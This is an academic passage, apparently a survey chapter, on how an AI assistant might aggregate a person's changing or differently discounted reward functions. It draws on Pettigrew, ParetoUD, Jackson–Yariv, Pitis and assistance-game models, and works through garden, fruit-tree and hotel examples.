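Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives little practical guidance because it leaves the weights so open. In one of the book's cases, Fernando can commit now to giving 10 percent of his pension to effective charities. He would like to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, partly because he is closer to his present self than to his retired one.

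Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable for her to favor the self with the better values. The theory allows this if she gives her retired self more weight, but then she is choosing the weights to fit a moral judgment she has already made. Burri still recommends the book, doubting that any work in decision theory can do much better.

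### Whether past wishes count at all

With fixed weights, the vegetable lover's wishes still influence the assistant at step 3, when the person no longer wants vegetables. Many philosophers think that wishes a person has given up should have no weight. Parfit asked whether his youthful ambition to be a poet gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost that ambition. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to decide partly by what they wanted ten years ago.

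In the garden example, though, ignoring past selves wastes work. Suppose the assistant gives equal weight to the present self and each future self, and none to past selves. At step 0, two of the four selves want vegetables, so it starts on the greenhouse. At step 1, only one of the remaining three does, and finishing the greenhouse ties with growing flowers three times, at 2 points each. By step 2, none of the remaining selves wants vegetables, so the assistant grows flowers. The greenhouse stays unfinished however the assistant breaks the tie. This shows that dropping old wishes is wasteful if the assistant has already worked toward them, but not that the person has any obligation to honor those wishes.

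Brandt discussed a harder case, which he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his life and has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past wishes don't count, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt suggested that one could disregard Bill's present wish because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that this would leave Bill with no wishes to guide him, because Brandt had already excluded the past ones.

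Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds his old values and feels tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and asks for a priest when a car crash leaves her dying. Her values really have changed, and it seems fine for her to call the priest. So the deathbed case doesn't show that past wishes count.

Pettigrew's own case for counting past preferences is based on sacrifice. Roshni's late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. If Roshni is nearly undecided about going, she can reasonably let that hope tip the balance. Blandine spent years working toward a life in music, at the expense of time with her friends, and that work helped her win a university place. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Pettigrew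 argues that she may also give her old wishes some weight, since she benefits from her past selves' sacrifices. He also defends a stronger principle: people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves must give those selves' preferences some weight.

The two cases differ because Blandine gave up her wish and Roshni's grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves never gave it up either, since they stopped existing while they still held it. This reply will persuade only people who already think of a person as a series of selves.

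To stop people from creating obligations by doing calculated favors, Pettigrew doesn't count anything done in the hope of compensation as a sacrifice. The early gardener went without vegetables for two steps to get a bigger harvest. That sounds like an investment, so on this account the flower lover has no duty to finish the greenhouse. Blandine's practice could also be an investment, since she was working toward a career she wanted. That depends on whether a past self is compensated when a later self carries out its plans.

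Bykvist's principle favors the self who is leading the life in question. The vegetable lover led only the first half of that life, so the principle doesn't determine which self to favor.

### Comparing one self's points with another's

Economists often treat a consumer's own choices as the standard for what the consumer should get, a principle known as consumer sovereignty. Strotz concluded that the principle has no meaning for decisions that stretch over time, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". If someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, the principle gives no basis for deciding which choice to respect. Treating the person as many people also raises the old problem of how to compare one person's utility with another's.

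Strotz suggested that people who overvalue the near future should be free to commit themselves to a plan, as long as it starts a couple of years from now. In the 1950s, Mr. Smith can judge the relative importance of his 1960 and 1970 selves as well as anybody can, because neither year is close enough to tempt him. The delay doesn't help when tastes change, because a gardener who loves vegetables today will favor them over flowers for any future year, however distant.

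A weight is meaningful only once the designer has fixed how much a point is worth in each reward function. If each flower point counted double, growing flowers at every step would score $8(1-w)$, and the switch would happen at $w \approx 0.57$ instead of 0.4. An assistant with equal weights would then grow flowers instead of building the greenhouse, even though the person's wishes would be the same.

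A single self's preferences between gambles show how much it values one outcome relative to another. Suppose the vegetable lover is indifferent between growing vegetables at every step and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the greenhouse harvest and a one-third chance of no vegetables. If no vegetables counts as 0, growing vegetables at every step is worth two-thirds as much as the greenhouse harvest. But these preferences can't show whether the vegetable lover's 6 points are worth more or less than the flower lover's 4. Pettigrew considers several ways to make that comparison.

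John Harsanyi proposed imagining being each person in turn and comparing the results. Applied to a person's earlier and later selves, this would mean judging whether it is better to be the vegetable lover with a greenhouse or the flower lover with a garden full of flowers. That judgment may be impossible across the kind of transformative change that L. A. Paul describes, such as becoming a parent.

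Another rule gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. In the garden example, this puts the switch at $w = 0.5$. At that weight, the even split scores about 0.42 and each extreme scores 0.5, so the even split still loses. Pettigrew objects that under this rule, merely imagining something better changes the value of everything else. If the flower lover imagined a display worth 8 points that was impossible to plant, the value of a garden full of flowers would drop from 1 to 0.5, and an assistant that weighted both selves equally would build the greenhouse instead.

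A more promising idea is to find something the person values as much as before. Pettigrew points out that this can't be a whole outcome, because it would include the things whose value has changed. At most, a small addition such as a bowl of ice cream may add as much value to an outcome as it used to. This gives the earlier and later selves a common unit for measuring value, but not a common zero point.

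A common unit isn't enough in Pettigrew's cases, because a person's choice can determine which later selves exist. He therefore also asks people to compare a change in how much they value one outcome with the gap between two outcomes. When the change is exogenous, the same selves exist whatever the assistant does. Moving one self's zero then adds the same amount to every plan's total, so a weighted sum needs only a common unit. To find that unit, suppose the person cares as much as ever about a quiet hour in the garden. If the vegetable lover would trade it for 2 vegetable points and the flower lover would trade it for 1 flower point, a flower point is twice the size of a vegetable point. The designer still has to trust the person's word that the quiet hour matters as much as it used to.

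### Protecting the reward function that does worst

Some rules, such as maximin, don't use weights. Maximin chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. If the assistant applies it to the vegetable and flower totals, the greenhouse and the all-flower plan both get 0, and the even split gets 2, which is the most any plan can get without a lottery. So maximin can choose the even split, a compromise that no weighted sum would choose.

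However, it doesn't determine when to grow vegetables and when to grow flowers. Six plans grow each twice, and they all tie even though their real-time totals vary between 0, 2 and 4. A designer could break the tie using the real-time total, which selects (2, 2, 4).

If the assistant can use lotteries, the result depends on whether it takes the lowest score before or after the lottery is settled. The lottery between the greenhouse and flowers has an expected total of 2.4 under each reward function, so it beats the split if the assistant compares expected totals. If the assistant takes the lowest score after the lottery is settled, that score is 0 whichever option is drawn, so the split wins.

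Maximin needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 10 points to every flower total doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the plans, because every plan gains equally. Under maximin, however, the vegetable total would then always be the lower one, so the assistant would build the greenhouse. Maximin also doesn't account for how much is at stake or how long a wish lasts. With the original scores, the assistant would choose the split even if the greenhouse were worth 600 points. A reward function the person held for one bad afternoon would get as much protection as one they had held for forty years.

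### Doing no worse than nothing

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every reachable reward function gives it an expected total, $J_\theta(\pi)$, at least as high as the one it gives to doing nothing:

$$J_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; J_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

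Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the others. The agent never has to compare one self's points with another's, since it compares each reward function's score only with that same function's score for inaction. Carroll and colleagues note that their other seven objectives can all lead to policies that leave the person worse off than having no AI system, according to at least one of the person's reward functions.

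Which plans the rule permits depends heavily on what happens if the assistant does nothing. If nobody else looks after the garden and it yields nothing, both totals are 0 and every plan passes. Without lotteries, the greenhouse, the all-flower plan and several mixtures are Pareto efficient, so ParetoUD permits any of them.

Suppose instead that the person would do the gardening themselves, growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice. If the assistant does nothing, the scores are (2, 2, 4). If it takes over and grows flowers first and vegetables second, the scores are (2, 2, 0), which still passes because the first two totals are unchanged. The lottery with expected totals of 2.4 also passes, and the rule ranks it above leaving the person alone, although it cuts the expected real-time total from 4 to 1.2. "Unambiguously desirable" therefore means only that no reward function gives the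 whole episode a lower expected score than doing nothing, and the person may still get less of what they want at the time.

In other cases, the rule allows only inaction. Suppose the garden yields 2 vegetables and 2 flowers at every step if the assistant leaves it alone. At any step, the assistant can devote the whole plot to one crop, which yields 3 of that crop and none of the other.

| Plan | Vegetable total | Flower total | Real-time total |
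|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the garden alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Only vegetables | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Only flowers | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Vegetables twice, then flowers twice | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the assistant grows only vegetables at $k$ steps and only flowers at $m$ steps, the vegetable total is $8 + k - 2m$ and the flower total is $8 + m - 2k$. For both totals to be at least 8, $k$ must be at least $2m$ and $m$ must be at least $2k$. This is possible only if $k$ and $m$ are both 0. Lotteries don't help, because the same inequalities apply to the average values of $k$ and $m$.

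So the assistant must leave the garden alone, although the last plan in the table would give the person more of what they want at every step. The assistant would also do nothing under maximin or a weighted sum with equal weights.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is conservative. They suggest that designers should perhaps reconsider building a system that has no way to do unambiguous good. That seems too strict for this garden, where the person would probably be glad of the help. The rule also gives every reachable reward function a veto, including one the person holds only briefly or while severely depressed.

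Inaction can also favor one reward function over the other. When Alice asks for fast food, doing nothing amounts to refusing. Ordering the food would be worse than doing nothing by her original reward function, so ParetoUD has the assistant refuse. But if Alice had a standing weekly order that the assistant could cancel, doing nothing would let the food arrive. Canceling the order would be worse than doing nothing by the reward function she holds that evening, so ParetoUD would have the assistant leave it in place.

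## Combining reward functions that discount the future differently

In the garden example, an assistant that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the vegetable and flower totals never abandons a plan. This depends on the example having no discounting. If each reward function has its own discount factor, a weighted sum can be time-inconsistent even when neither function alone would ever lead the assistant to change its plan.

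Suppose the gardener has two lasting attitudes to the fruit on a tree, one patient and one impatient, each represented by a reward function. Before discounting, both functions give 1 point for picking ripe fruit immediately and 1.25 points for picking it one step later. The patient function has a discount factor of 0.9 and the impatient function has a discount factor of 0.5. The assistant adds the two functions with equal weights.

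| | Patient | Impatient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick now | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick one step later | 1.125 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| Seen from step 0, pick at step 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.350 |
| Seen from step 0, pick at step 11 | 0.392 | 0.001 | 0.393 |

If the fruit is ripe now, the assistant picks it. If the fruit will ripen at step 10, the assistant plans at step 0 to wait until step 11. But at step 10 it adds the functions again with equal weights, gets 2 for picking and 1.75 for waiting, and picks the fruit. An assistant with only the patient function would always wait, and one with only the impatient function would always pick.

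The reversal happens because the impatient function gives almost no value to anything ten steps away, so the distant plan depends almost entirely on the patient function. Seen from step 0, the sum discounts step 1 by a factor of 0.7 relative to step 0, but step 11 by about 0.9 relative to step 10. Adding two exponential curves with different discount rates doesn't produce an exponential curve, so the combined weights fail the condition for consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved.

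### Why a better formula doesn't help

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes the same reversal in a household. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has 0.8. When their discounted utilities are added together, 10 units of satisfaction today beats 15 tomorrow, by 20 to 19.5. If both options are a day further away, the 15 wins, by 13.35 to 13. When a group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding up everyone's utility gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$. This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe impatient individuals.

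The problem isn't limited to sums. Jackson and Yariv prove a theorem about any smooth function $V$ that scores streams of consumption for a group, under these assumptions:

- All members experience the same stream, and member $i$ values it at $\sum_t \delta_i^t u_i(c_t)$, where $\delta_i$ is that member's discount factor and $u_i$ is the satisfaction from consuming $c_t$.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, $V$ ranks it higher too. This is called unanimity.
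- The ranking of two streams doesn't change if the same period of consumption comes before both of them. It also doesn't depend on what happens in periods where the two are identical.

The last assumption is their definition of time consistency. They conclude that $V$ must use the discount factor of one of the members. If no two members have the same discount factor, $V$ follows only that member's preferences. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), restates this result to say that every efficient and non-dictatorial method of combining the members' utilities must be time-inconsistent.

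The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent $V$ has to be an exponentially discounted sum with a single discount factor. It then shows that any factor that doesn't belong to a member violates unanimity. In the fruit example, a designer might try 0.7, halfway between the two. Consider a change of plan that adds 0.47 points at step 0, takes away 1.4 at step 1 and adds 1 at step 2. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the change is worth

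$$0.47 - 1.4\,\delta + \delta^2.$$

This expression is +0.02 at both 0.5 and 0.9, but −0.02 at 0.7, the lowest point of the parabola. The assistant would therefore refuse a change that scores higher under both of the functions it is supposed to combine. A similar three-step change exists for any other discount factor between the members' own. A factor higher than everyone's is easier to rule out, because the assistant would accept some delays that every member thinks are too long. The last part of the proof shows that the satisfaction function $u$ must also match that of the member whose discount factor $V$ uses.

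If the members share a discount factor, averaging their satisfaction functions is time-consistent, respects unanimity and counts everyone, so the theorem doesn't rule out a compromise. The weighted sum in the garden example works because both reward functions count all steps equally, which means they share a discount factor.

### Letting the weights drift

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency asks for more than sticking to a plan. It also requires the group to rank possible futures in the same way at every date, which they call time invariance. Without that extra requirement, a group can be consistent without a dictator. It can do this by making its weights at step $\tau$ proportional to

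$$w_i\,\delta_i^{\tau},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight at step 0. (Ma (2023), in a correction to *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, showed that these weights always work but aren't always the only ones that do. If all the discount rates are different, no others work.)

In the fruit example, the weights inherited from step 0 shift quickly toward the patient function:

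| Step | Patient weight | Impatient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

At step 10, picking the fruit is worth 1 point and waiting is worth about 1.12, so the assistant waits as planned. Waiting is better whenever the patient function has more than 75 percent of the weight, which it does from step 2 onward.

Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which participants chose on behalf of others with assigned discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices. None of them made a plan and then had a chance to abandon it, so the experiments can't show whether they would have kept to one.

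### Rewards that depend on elapsed time

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a related theorem about AI agents that serve several objectives. One example is an agent that combines work and play, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Apart from some technical conditions, Pitis makes three assumptions. The combined preferences must obey the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choosing between gambles, so the agent can represent them by an expected value. They must be dynamically consistent, which means that taking a step doesn't change how the agent ranks what comes after it. They must also satisfy Pareto indifference, which means that if two prospects are equally good by every objective, they are equally good overall.

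By an older theorem of John Harsanyi's, the gambling axioms and Pareto indifference make the combined value a weighted sum, $V = \sum_i w_i V_i$, apart from a constant. Each objective's value is today's reward plus its discount factor $\gamma_i$ times its value from the next step onward, $V_i'$. If the combined value has the same form, with a single discount factor $\gamma$, the parts that concern the future have to match:

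$$\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i V_i' = \gamma \sum_i w_i V_i' + \text{constant}.$$

When the values $V_i'$ can vary independently, this holds only if $w_i(\gamma_i - \gamma) = 0$ for every objective, so any objective with a discount factor other than $\gamma$ must have a weight of zero. For example, if two objectives have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, no single $\gamma$ can match both, so at least one of them must have a weight of zero.

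Pitis avoids this result with a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on more than the present state and action. The agent stores one extra number for each objective. The number starts at $w_i$, and the agent multiplies it by $\gamma_i$ after every step. The reward at step $t$ is then

$$\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t} R_i(s_t, a_t),$$

which the agent adds up without any further discounting. These are the drifting weights in another form. The same fruit in the same tree earns a different reward at step 10 than at step 0, so the agent needs to know how much time has passed. If the designer adds the stored numbers to the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. With constant discount factors, a step counter is enough.

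In *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, Milgrom (2024) completes the proof of a result Arrow proposed about several agents with different discount factors and a policy that depends only on the state. If any state can follow any other, every efficient policy is the favorite policy of a single agent. An efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and the weights must shift toward the more patient agents over time. Because the policy depends only on the state, it can't change as the weights shift. It must therefore also be best for the eventual weights, when only the most patient agent with any initial weight still counts. The theorem doesn't hold if the state records the date.

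### What each way out costs

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people own a hotel and each earns \$3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, each loses \$1 million instead of earning \$3 million, and after that each earns \$6 million a year. The patient owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and would expand immediately. The impatient owner has a discount factor of 1/3 and would never expand. The sum of their discounted incomes is highest if they expand after two years.

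An assistant that resets to equal weights every year will always find that waiting two more years is best, so it never expands. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because expanding this year has a lower total than any other plan, including never expanding.

| How the assistant decides | Fruit that ripens at step 10 | Hotel | Owners' total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, renewed at every step | Picks it at once | Never expands | \$13.5 million |
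| Weights inherited from step 0 | Waits | Expands after two years | \$14.1 million |
| Patient function only | Waits | Expands at once | \$13.0 million |
| Impatient function only | Picks it at once | Never expands | \$13.5 million |

In both examples, renewing the equal weights leads to the outcome that the impatient function alone would produce. The patient function influences only plans that the assistant never carries out.

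Remembering the elapsed time gives the best total, but that total uses the weights from step 0. Pitis acknowledges that this makes the first period a kind of dictator over all later ones. Someone also has to decide when step 0 was. If the gardener reinstalls the assistant at step 10 and its counter restarts, the assistant will pick the fruit. Pitis suggests compromises such as committing for only a fixed number of steps at a time, or gradually discounting the influence of earlier preferences. Both give later periods more influence but allow some inconsistency.

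The agent usually needs little memory. Bahmani and colleagues prove that it needs only a step counter, and that it can eventually follow the most patient owner's favorite policy permanently. A computer can find the best strategy efficiently unless two discount factors are extremely close. With factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, their method has to plan 120,324 steps ahead. Finding the best strategy without a counter is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, and that strategy can be worse. For example, without a counter, if the hotel's assistant expands with a probability of 1/4 each year, the expected total is \$13.7 million. Tracking time can also help an agent learn. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-consistent method, whose policy changes with time, reached high returns faster than an earlier, time-inconsistent method.

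Putting one function in control requires no memory and never causes a reversal, but the other function has no influence, and the hotel does worst when the patient owner decides alone. Researchers have looked for ways to give up less. Billot and Qu (2025), in *Stationary altruism and time consistency*, apply the unanimity condition to only some comparisons, which lets a group stay consistent without a dictator. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers gambles over when a reward will arrive. It finds that a group can respect unanimity and avoid a dictator if its preferences don't have to take the form of expected discounted utility. Others accept the inconsistency and plan around it. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) does this for a company whose shareholders differ in patience. It looks for an equilibrium between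 the planner's present and future decisions, much as a planner that foresees change does.

### One person or several people

Whether the weights should drift depends partly on whose reward functions are being combined. Millner and Heal describe twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years. A planner who then resets the weights to equal would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share of the benefit.

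Jackson and Yariv suggest that their theorem also applies to several motives within one person. Armstrong models such a person, who has a long-term reward and a short-term one that shrinks faster with distance in time. The person resets the weights at every turn, whereas freezing the sum at turn 0 is the same as letting the weights drift. Armstrong objected that freezing almost wipes out the short-term reward. The example of the twins doesn't resolve this objection, because Ada's influence shrinks after she has spent her money, while the drift depends only on elapsed time. If the tree first bears fruit at step 10, the impatient function will have lost nearly all its weight before the gardener gets any fruit.

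The theorems don't apply directly to a gardener who is impatient at twenty and patient at fifty, since only one discount factor is in force at any time. They matter if a designer combines the two reward functions and counts both throughout. Even then, the older gardener may be more like a later generation than like Bertha. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers oil and each generation decides how much to extract. They expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because earlier citizens no longer have a vote. They are predicting this behavior, not defending it.

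Different discount factors can also come from uncertainty about a single person's situation. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) mentions a decision maker who discounts the future because of a constant but unknown risk of not surviving. Similarly, the gardener may rent the garden and think the chance of keeping it from one step to the next is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. If the gardener still has the garden at step 10, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the chance is 0.9 to 99.7 percent, which is also the patient function's weight by then. The weights drift here because of evidence, and an assistant that went back to equal weights would be ignoring it. But if the assistant is unsure how impatient the gardener is by temperament, the passing of ten steps provides no evidence about that, so the assistant doesn't have the same reason to shift the weights.

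## Helping a person whose goal moves and cannot be seen

So far the garden assistant has been able to see what the gardener wants, but a real assistant usually has to infer it from what the person does. The standard model of this problem is the assistance game, in which a person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the problem formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person and the agent both know the probability distribution from which a starting state and a reward parameter $\theta$ are drawn, but only the person sees $\theta$. At every step both act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the agent's. The agent scores well only if it does what the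 person wants, so it has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the person has a reason to teach it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that this removes the agent's incentive to deceive the person, because its score depends on the true reward function rather than the person's feedback.

Teaching a robot what one wants can require acting differently than one would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with $\theta = 0.52$ would make two paperclips if working alone. But the robot would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of about 48 points. If the person instead makes one of each and the robot infers that they value the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

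In this game $\theta$ never changes, so the initial-reward, final-reward and real-time objectives are the same. If $\theta$ can change, the designer again has to choose among them. Rewarding both players at each step according to the person's current $\theta$ gives the real-time objective.

### Updating a belief about a goal that can flip

Suppose the gardener's goal switches between vegetables and flowers with probability $q$ at each step, whatever the assistant does. Let $b$ be the probability the assistant gives to vegetables. Before it sees anything new, it allows for a flip:

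$$b^- = (1-q)\,b + q\,(1-b).$$

Then it sees the gardener's action $a^H$ and applies Bayes' rule:

$$b' = \frac{b^-\,P(a^H \mid \text{vegetables})}{b^-\,P(a^H \mid \text{vegetables}) + (1-b^-)\,P(a^H \mid \text{flowers})}.$$

For example, suppose the gardener picks up one seed packet per step, and it suits their current goal 80 percent of the time. Each vegetable packet then multiplies the odds that the goal is vegetables by 4. An assistant that starts at even odds and assumes the goal never moves will put the odds at about a million to one after ten vegetable packets. If the gardener then switches to flowers, the assistant needs to see eleven flower packets before it favors flowers.

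An assistant that allows for flips never becomes that certain:

| Flip probability $q$ | Highest probability it can give to vegetables | Flower packets it then needs to favor flowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches 100% | One more than the vegetable packets so far |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2 |

A higher $q$ makes the assistant notice changes sooner, but also makes it more likely to infer a change that hasn't happened. For example, a gardener who still wants vegetables will pick two flower packets in a row 4 percent of the time.

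What the assistant must estimate depends on its objective. Under the real-time objective, it must estimate the gardener's current goal and forecast future ones. An initial-reward assistant must work out what the gardener wanted at step 0, and later actions are progressively weaker evidence of that. With $q = 0.1$, a gardener who started out wanting vegetables picks a vegetable packet at step 10 with probability 53 percent, compared with 47 percent for one who started out wanting flowers.

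Some actions fit both goals, and then even a careful observer can stay wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second can take its next block either at the side or on top. If the robot gives the first shape a probability of $b$, seeing the person place a block at the side raises this to only

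$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

even if the person never makes a mistake. When $b$ is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot completes the second shape, and the person has no move that would stop it.

Their example has a fixed goal, but a change of mind can easily put a robot in the same position, because the robot will still be confident of the old goal. If it was certain that the goal was the second shape and allows a 10 percent chance of a flip, it gives the first shape a probability of 10 percent, which the block at the side raises to 18 percent.

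Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot expect the person to choose actions for what they convey. Someone who wants the second shape would then place the block on top, because placing it at the side could mislead the robot. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. They prove that in a certain class of games, one such action is enough for the robot to identify the goal.

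### Learning what the person's actions mean

To infer the person's goal with Bayes' rule, the assistant must know how likely each action is under each goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who must learn this as they play. In each round $t$, the person sees their own current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on $\theta^{(t)}$. Preferences can change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the change is exogenous. The sum of the players' rewards is the real-time total, because each round is scored by the preference held in that round.

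Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare this total with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. One policy sets the person's action for each preference, and the other sets the assistant's response to each action. A fixed pair can still adapt when the person's wishes change, because the person's action changes too. It is therefore a more demanding standard than a fixed policy that has no information about what the person currently wants.

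Their algorithms earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the benchmark's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

The guarantee fails if preferences can change in response to how the game is going. Suppose the person has three possible wishes but only two signals. In hindsight, a pair of policies that ignored the rarest wish would have satisfied the person in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who has watched the players can always choose a wish that they will get right at most half the time. The players therefore fall short of that pair by at least 1/6 of a point per round, however long they play.

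In this model, only what the players have learned carries over from one round to the next. The assistant can't start a greenhouse or plant permanent beds, so the model doesn't cover the decision to give up an option.

### When to give up an option

Suppose the assistant knows today's goal and can commit to it for good. Let $m_k$ be the chance that the goal $k$ steps from now is the same as today's. The goal will match at the next step if it matches now and doesn't flip, or if it doesn't match now and does flip:

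$$m_{k+1} = (1-q)\,m_k + q\,(1-m_k).$$

At each step, the gap between $m_k$ and 1/2 shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$. Since $m_0 = 1$,

$$m_k = \tfrac12\big(1 + (1-2q)^k\big).$$

Committing pays 1.2 points at every step when the gardener's goal matches the commitment, and 0 otherwise. Staying flexible pays 1 point at every step, if the assistant can see the goal and serve it. These are the totals over ten steps, counting today:

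| Flip probability $q$ | Committing | Staying flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 10 |

Commitment and flexibility do equally well when $q$ is about 0.047, or one flip every 21 steps on average. Over 100 steps, they do equally well when $q$ is about 0.0044, or one flip every 230 steps. In both cases, the threshold is slightly less than half an expected flip per episode, and flexibility is better above it. So a commitment that makes sense for a week's work may be a mistake over a year, even if the gardener changes goals no more often.

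These totals use the real-time objective. Under the initial-reward objective, committing is worth 12 points whatever $q$ is, and a change-ignoring planner also expects 12. A change-foreseeing planner has even more reason to commit. Staying flexible is worth only 7.2 points at $q = 0.1$ when judged by today's wishes, because the assistant's later choices will often serve the other goal.

Strotz remarked that people who are uncertain about their future tastes will pay for options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proved a kind of converse. Kreps, like Gul and Pesendorfer, studies choices between menus, or sets of options. A person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. They can then strictly prefer the union of two menus to either one, which can't happen if they know what they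 will want.

Kreps needs one more condition, which is that if adding some options to a set brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that set brings none either. With finitely many options, a ranking of sets meets both conditions exactly when it fits a formula of this kind:

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{a \in x} U(a, s).$$

Each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, and $U(a,s)$ is how good option $a$ is by that taste, scaled by how much the taste counts. The person therefore chooses as if "uncertain about future tastes". If the gardener will want vegetables with probability 0.9 and flowers otherwise, a box of vegetable seed is worth 0.9 points, a box of flower seed is worth 0.1, and a box with both is worth 1. Each choice is scored by the taste the person holds when making it, as in the real-time objective. The people Gul and Pesendorfer describe instead judge their later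 choices by their present taste, so they may pay to remove an option.

An assistant can't learn $q$ from such choices alone. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard versions of the formula can't separate how likely a taste is from how strongly the person would feel it. The seed boxes would rank the same way if the two tastes were equally likely but the vegetable lover cared nine times as much. Sadowski addresses this by letting the choice between sets depend on outside circumstances. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's theory to decisions over many periods, and one of its versions lets the next taste depend on the present one, as in the flip model.

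### A robot that acted irreversibly more often

The calculation suggests that a robot should be more careful with irreversible actions when the person's goal moves more often. Mayer's (2024) MIT master's thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, started from the similar idea that an agent expecting preferences to change may be more averse to such actions. The thesis studies small assistance games with two or four nodes, in which the goal changes position. An irreversible action permanently removes a transition (a possible move from one state to another).

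When the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took irreversible actions when the person acted optimally.

This may be because the calculation lets a flexible assistant see the goal. The choice of objective is probably not the reason. The players in an assistance game share the person's reward, so with a moving goal the robot presumably optimizes the real-time total, as in the calculation. But if the goal is hidden and the gardener acts at random, the assistant learns nothing about it after today. Its best guess is that the goal hasn't changed, so over ten steps at $q = 0.1$ flexibility is worth 7.2 points instead of 10, while committing is worth 8.7. With a random gardener, committing is 20 percent better at every value of $q$.

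That explains why a robot might give up options when its partner's actions are uninformative, but not why it would do so more often as the goal moves faster. One way to get this pattern is to make the irreversible action a safe choice instead of a bet on today's goal. Suppose the assistant can plant a permanent mixed border that pays 0.75 points at every step, starting immediately, whichever goal the gardener has. With a random gardener, the assistant serves the first goal until the chance that it still holds drops below 75 percent, and then plants the border:

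| Flip probability $q$ | When it plants the border |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Not within ten steps |
| 0.1 | Step 4 |
| 0.2 | Step 2 |
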